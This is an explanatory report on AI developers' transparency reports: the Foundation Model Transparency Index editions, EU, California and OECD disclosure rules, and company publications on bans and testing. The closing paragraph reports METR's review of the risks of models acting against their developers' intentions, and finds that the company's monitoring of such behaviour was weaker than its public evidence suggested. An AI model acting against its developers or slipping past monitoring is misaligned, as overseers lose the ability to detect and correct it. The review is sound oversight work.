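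Most answers describe the organization as a whole, so a developer can explain its general approach to testing without giving results for any particular model. It can leave out confidential information, and it faces no penalty for giving little detail or for not taking part. Twenty organizations submitted reports in the first round in 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

### Five indicators compared

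The three-part test from 2024 also works on the newer texts. The table applies it to five indicators and shows how many of the original six policies matched each one.

| Indicator | Matches in 2024 | EU rules and code | SB 53 | OECD framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data sources | 3 of 6 | Yes, in a public summary | No | Partly; asks whether the developer discloses them |
| Training compute | 2 of 6 | Yes, for authorities on request | No | No |
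| Energy use | 1 of 6 | Yes, for authorities on request | No | No; asks about work to reduce environmental risks |
| Evaluation of intentional harm | 5 of 6 | Yes, for the AI Office, if the model has systemic risk | Yes, public summary of catastrophic risks from large developers | Yes, public description of testing |
| Usage policy enforcement | 0 of 6 | No; asks only for the policy | No; asks only for restrictions on use | No |

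The EU covers four of the five subjects, but the public routinely sees only the information about data sources. Intentional harm is the only subject that all three instruments cover, although SB 53 leaves out most everyday misuse, such as small-scale fraud or harassment.

None of the three instruments covers how developers enforce their usage policies. A chatbot developer that banned 100,000 users in a year could satisfy all three without disclosing the bans. This gap is odd, because the Digital Services Act already makes large platforms publish enforcement figures.

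### Did the proposal influence these rules?

Bommasani helped write the EU code. The transparency chapter lists him as vice-chair of its working group, alongside Nuria Oliver as co-chair, and Wan and colleagues count him among the code's 13 independent authors. His role doesn't show that the code's form came from the proposal, because the AI Act had already fixed most of the subjects the form covers. The drafters had more freedom over precision and method. In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues had criticized government policies for not specifying how precise a figure must be, and the form specifies this for data, compute, energy and model size. That makes some influence likely, but the chapter does not cite the proposal.

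Wan and colleagues also write that the 2023 Index "was incorporated into" the AI Act's transparency requirements and the Eshoo-Beyer bill. They run the Index, so they are claiming influence for their own work. The Index could have influenced both, since it came out in October 2023, two months before negotiators agreed on the Act and the bill reached Congress. "Foundation Model Transparency Reports" came out in 2024, too late to have shaped either.

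Governments also influenced the researchers. The White House commitments and the G7 code had already called for transparency reports in 2023, and the proposal aimed to make those calls specific. Wan and colleagues later aligned the Index's 2025 indicators with the categories in the EU's training data template.

Two authors of the 2024 proposal influenced California's SB 53, at least indirectly, through an expert report that Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned after vetoing an earlier AI safety bill. Bommasani was the first-named author of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and Percy Liang also contributed. The report recommended greater transparency from developers, and the governor's office described SB 53 as a response to its recommendations. The resemblance between the two kinds of transparency report is weaker evidence of influence, because governments were already using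 the term and SB 53's short list omits the data, labor, compute and energy indicators that make up most of the proposal's upstream section.

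## Have developers published such reports?

In 2024, fourteen developers filled in reports much like the proposed ones, and seven did so again in 2025, both times because the Index's team asked them to. Some companies also publish regular reports unprompted, but they mostly choose the contents themselves.

### The 2024 reports

For the first Index, the researchers searched for information each developer had made public. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked 19 developers to report on the same 100 indicators themselves, and 14 agreed. Over several weeks of emails and video calls, the companies could contest their scores or disclose more. The researchers published each report after the company approved it, and described these reports as "rudimentary forms" of transparency reports.

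Unlike the sample report, each of these described a single developer's model. They followed four of the six principles, since outsiders had chosen the contents and every company answered the same questions in one place. Entries varied in how much context they gave and how fully they explained their methods. Further reports would appear only if the team ran another edition.

The companies validated their reports, but this validation was not an audit. Writer, which sells AI to businesses, disclosed that it had trained its model on 1,024 chips for 74 days, or 910,000 chip-hours. But 1,024 chips running for 74 days would total 1.8 million chip-hours, almost exactly twice as many. Unless half the chips were idle, one of Writer's three numbers is wrong.

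### Why scores rose in 2024

The mean score rose from 37 to 58. On average, the developers disclosed new information on 16.6 indicators, which accounted for 14.2 points, or about two-thirds of the rise. For example, Writer disclosed its energy use (812 megawatt-hours) and emissions (207 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent) for the first time, and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, released its first model card for Jurassic-2.

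Companies also earned points by explaining that a question did not apply. Disclosure about data labor rose from 17 to 50 percent of the available points, partly because three developers said they used no outside workers. Without those three developers, it rose to 36 percent. OpenAI's only new disclosure was that it had withdrawn its tool for detecting machine-written text because the tool was inaccurate. This implied that OpenAI could not detect GPT-4's output.

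About 7 points of the rise remain. The change in which companies took part explains little of it. The eight developers in both editions gained 19 points on average, from about 39 to 58, and the six newcomers averaged only a point less.

The researchers probably also missed some public information in 2023, when the search relied on people alone. In the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for information about six companies alongside the human team. For the average company, the agent found more than the team did on 13 indicators and less on 8, though not everything it found would earn a point. When developers wrote the reports themselves, they had good reason to point out public information that the researchers had missed.

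Gains also varied widely around the 19-point average. AI21 Labs gained 50 points, the group behind the open model StarCoder gained 32, and Amazon gained 29, while the other five developers gained about 8 each on average. The team scored five of the eight developers on a different model from the year before, so the cleanest comparison is among the three whose model stayed the same. Of these, AI21 Labs gained 50 points, Meta 6 and OpenAI 1.

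Being asked evidently led AI21 Labs to disclose much more, but had almost no effect on OpenAI, which received the same questions and declined to answer many of them. AI21 Labs' response fits the argument that some companies are silent only because nobody there has considered disclosure, but that argument does not explain OpenAI's refusals.

Disclosure on some subjects hardly improved at any company. The score for access to training data fell from 20 to 7 percent of the available points. No developer met the indicators on affected market sectors, affected individuals, usage reports or the geography of use. Some companies told Bommasani and colleagues that they feared lawsuits over their data or wanted to protect trade secrets. Others said they didn't have the information, or depended on a cloud provider or customer for it. Large companies also found it hard to get lawyers, engineers, product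 managers and executives to agree on a release, and an estimate of the work involved that counted only measurement would leave this out.

### The 2025 edition

For the third edition of the Index, published in December 2025, the team contacted 23 companies and scored 13. AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer submitted their own reports, and all seven had taken part the year before. The share of contacted companies that agreed to report fell from 74 to 30 percent, according to Bommasani and colleagues.

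The team compiled reports for Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI because it considered these companies too important to leave out. Stanford CRFM (2025), the research center behind the Index, published all 13 reports together. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that declined to take part. One company said it did not consider itself an AI developer, and another said it was too busy. A third argued that this kind of transparency did not suit a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest-scoring companies also sell to businesses.

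The mean score was 40.69. IBM scored 95, the Index's highest ever, followed by Writer with 72 and AI21 Labs with 66. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. Anthropic scored 46, Google 41, Amazon 39, OpenAI 35 and Meta 31. The paper also gives 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, but only 46 and 31 fit its mean. Wan and colleagues suspect that the largest companies want to avoid the bottom of the ranking but gain little from reaching the top. Business customers may have more use for the information, since they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it. Some developers said in 2024 that they took part because customers asked about their transparency.

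The reports had improved. The team gave companies an example answer for every indicator and asked them to state facts directly instead of linking to other documents, a weakness of the sample report. IBM copied the format of the examples almost throughout. It put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million: $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for hyperparameter searches (trial runs to find good training settings), the final pre-training run, and later training and experiments. Writer was the only other company to disclose its model's cost.

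Even IBM's report needs careful reading, because the risk entry that Wan and colleagues quote gives test results for Granite 3.0, although the Index scored IBM on Granite 3.3. It is also easier to be open about a model that cost $10 million than about a frontier model. The developers thought to use the most computing power were the most secretive about how much they used.

Some companies now state explicitly in their reports what they won't disclose, much as the proposal asked. Amazon acknowledged not disclosing information for 33 indicators, and Google for 30. Anthropic, which commented on a report the team had compiled for it, gave the same sentence about proprietary information and competitive advantage for 27 indicators, from which readers learn little. Google sometimes gave more specific explanations. It endorsed an industry method for measuring compute but would not publish the result,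 arguing that the number could reveal its approach to competitors and help attackers when combined with other details. As with GPT-4, readers can't tell how much of the refusal is due to security concerns.

Kevin Klyman, who helped write both the proposal and the Index, took a job at Google in October 2025. According to Wan and colleagues, the team had finalized all scores by then, Klyman did no further work on the project, and Bommasani independently reviewed his contributions. He could still have had a conflict of interest while considering the job, but Google's score fell from 47 to 41, so there is no obvious sign of favorable treatment.

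A year later, the December 2025 edition was still the latest.

### Did developers become less open?

Stanford HAI announced the 2025 results as a decline in transparency, but the drop in the mean score from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret because most of the indicators changed. Of the 100 indicators used in 2025, nine were the same as before, 55 were new, and 36 came from changing, splitting or merging old ones.

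Many indicators became stricter. A developer could previously earn a point by describing a language model's capabilities in very general terms, such as "text generation", but now had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model to have. To earn a point for a reproducible test, it had to publish the code and prompts. A few changes made points easier to earn. Developers could list their five largest data sources instead of all of them, and could get credit for explaining that another company held the required information. The list also gained an indicator for statistics on usage policy enforcement.

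The companies changed too. The published scores allow a comparison that removes some of this effect:

| Companies compared | Mean in 2024 | Mean in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scored in each year (14, then 13) | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven that submitted reports in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

Most of the drop therefore came from a change in which companies were included. The four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, well below the average for the five developers that left. Among the seven that reported both times, large gains by IBM and Writer nearly offset losses by the other five, including a 29-point loss by Meta. Since the new indicators were mostly harder, a fall of less than two points is weak evidence that these seven became less open as a group.

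Information that companies stopped disclosing is better evidence. In 2024 AI21 Labs reported that training its model took 6 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations and 570 to 760 megawatt-hours of energy, and emitted 200 to 300 tons of carbon dioxide equivalent. A year later it gave none of these figures for its new model and instead mentioned its computing suppliers' sustainability programs. It also stopped disclosing the size of its training data. OpenAI stopped naming its compute provider, which it had earlier identified as Microsoft Azure. Meta reported using 16,000 chips for Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it gave the type of chip and the total chip-hours, not the number of chips.

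The companies did not erase the old information, and some had moved to a different kind of model. Mistral, for example, lost 37 points after the team scored a closed model instead of an open one. Still, AI21 Labs had shown that it could estimate energy use, so technical difficulty probably doesn't explain why it later didn't disclose an estimate.

Companies that submitted their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, while those whose reports the team compiled averaged 25. Companies with more to disclose, or less to fear from disclosing it, may have been more willing to take part, so the gap doesn't show that reporting makes a company more open. Scores on six indicators support this explanation. These indicators depend on something that has to be public anyway, such as a model's weights or terms of use, so a company gains little on them by writing a report. The companies that submitted reports still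 averaged 4.6 of those six points, while the others averaged 3.5.

Reporting itself probably also contributed, because outsiders cannot easily find out how a company organizes its staff or what it spent on training. But the gap depends heavily on the three top scorers. Anthropic, which did not submit a report, scored higher than Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which did.

### Companies' own reports

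Of the companies' own publications, Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a section of its website, most resembles a social media transparency report. Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million banned accounts and 36,000 appeals for July to December 2024, and it upheld about 1,500 of those appeals. For the following six months, Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals. A later edition links to the figures for both periods.

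Bans fell by more than a third between the two periods, but misuse may not have fallen, because a count of bans leaves out undetected misuse. The number of successful appeals also does not give an error rate for bans, because about 97 percent of the bans in the first period were not appealed.

The hub also covers government requests for user data. For 2024, Anthropic reported between 0 and 99 US national security letters, orders and directives, affecting between 0 and 99 accounts. In February 2026 the company added its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), on services covered by that act. The report presents figures and explanations in templates set by regulation, so Anthropic did not choose that part of the hub's contents.

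In other parts of the hub, Anthropic decides what to include. Anthropic (2026) describes how it is meeting its voluntary commitments under headings it chose, on a page last updated in July 2026. The company also publishes accounts of individual cases of misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) describes a September report on activity the company had disrupted since December 2025, in seven areas including cyberattacks, fraud and influence campaigns. Such cases give details of what people attempt with the models that totals leave out, but they don't show how common the attempts are.

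Microsoft has published a report every year since 2024. According to *Microsoft expands AI oversight in 2026 transparency report* (Lagonsin, 2026), the latest is the third and mainly covers the company's internal standards, tools for testing and monitoring, and work with outside groups. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) mentions, for example, an alliance with 18 universities to probe AI systems for weaknesses. The company organizes the report around the four functions of a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST): govern, map, measure and manage. The framework gives the report a recognizable structure but doesn't specify which facts a company must publish. Microsoft answered the Index's 100 questions in 2024 for Phi-2, a small open model, but declined in 2025 while continuing to publish its own report, whose contents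 it controls.

OpenAI's system cards cover particular models. The company was one of four in the 2025 Index that tested its model for risks before release and published the results at release, and one of three that disclosed how well its safeguards worked. But its disclosures on o3, its flagship model in May 2025, earned no points for compute or basic information about the model, such as its size.

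The o3 system card also gives less information on enforcement than the GPT-4 card did. In the GPT-4 card, OpenAI explained how it combined human reviewers with automated systems, and when it might warn, suspend or ban a user. The passage Wan and colleagues found in the o3 card covers only the model's ability to refuse to create an image if a request may break the rules. But OpenAI has added to a card after release. According to Wan and colleagues, an addendum to the GPT-5 card gives significantly more information about effects on users' mental health than Anthropic provides.

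| | Anthropic's hub | Microsoft's report | OpenAI's o3 system card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the contents? | Anthropic, except in the EU report | Microsoft, using NIST's framework | OpenAI |
| Comparable with other companies' reports? | Only the EU report has a common format | No common format | No common format |
| Does it recur? | Yes; enforcement figures cover six months | Yes, yearly | No; each card covers a model release |
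| Does it count usage policy enforcement? | Yes, bans and appeals | Not a main subject | No |

All three are fairly easy to find and clearly structured, so they satisfy those two principles reasonably well. They do worse on independent specification and standardization. Their coverage of context and method varies within each publication. For instance, Anthropic explains that a team designs systems to detect violations, but a reader also needs to know how those systems changed to compare bans from one half-year to the next.

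No company is known to have named the 2024 proposal as its model. Anthropic links its summary to voluntary commitments, and Microsoft uses NIST's framework. The proposal's clearest direct influence is on the reports companies wrote for the Index, whose team also wrote the proposal.

### Checking what companies withhold

None of these publications lets the public check most of the information that a company withholds. The evaluation group METR had a rare chance to check such information for its October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which concerned the danger of models acting against their developers' intentions. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested. METR still tentatively agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe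 was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities.
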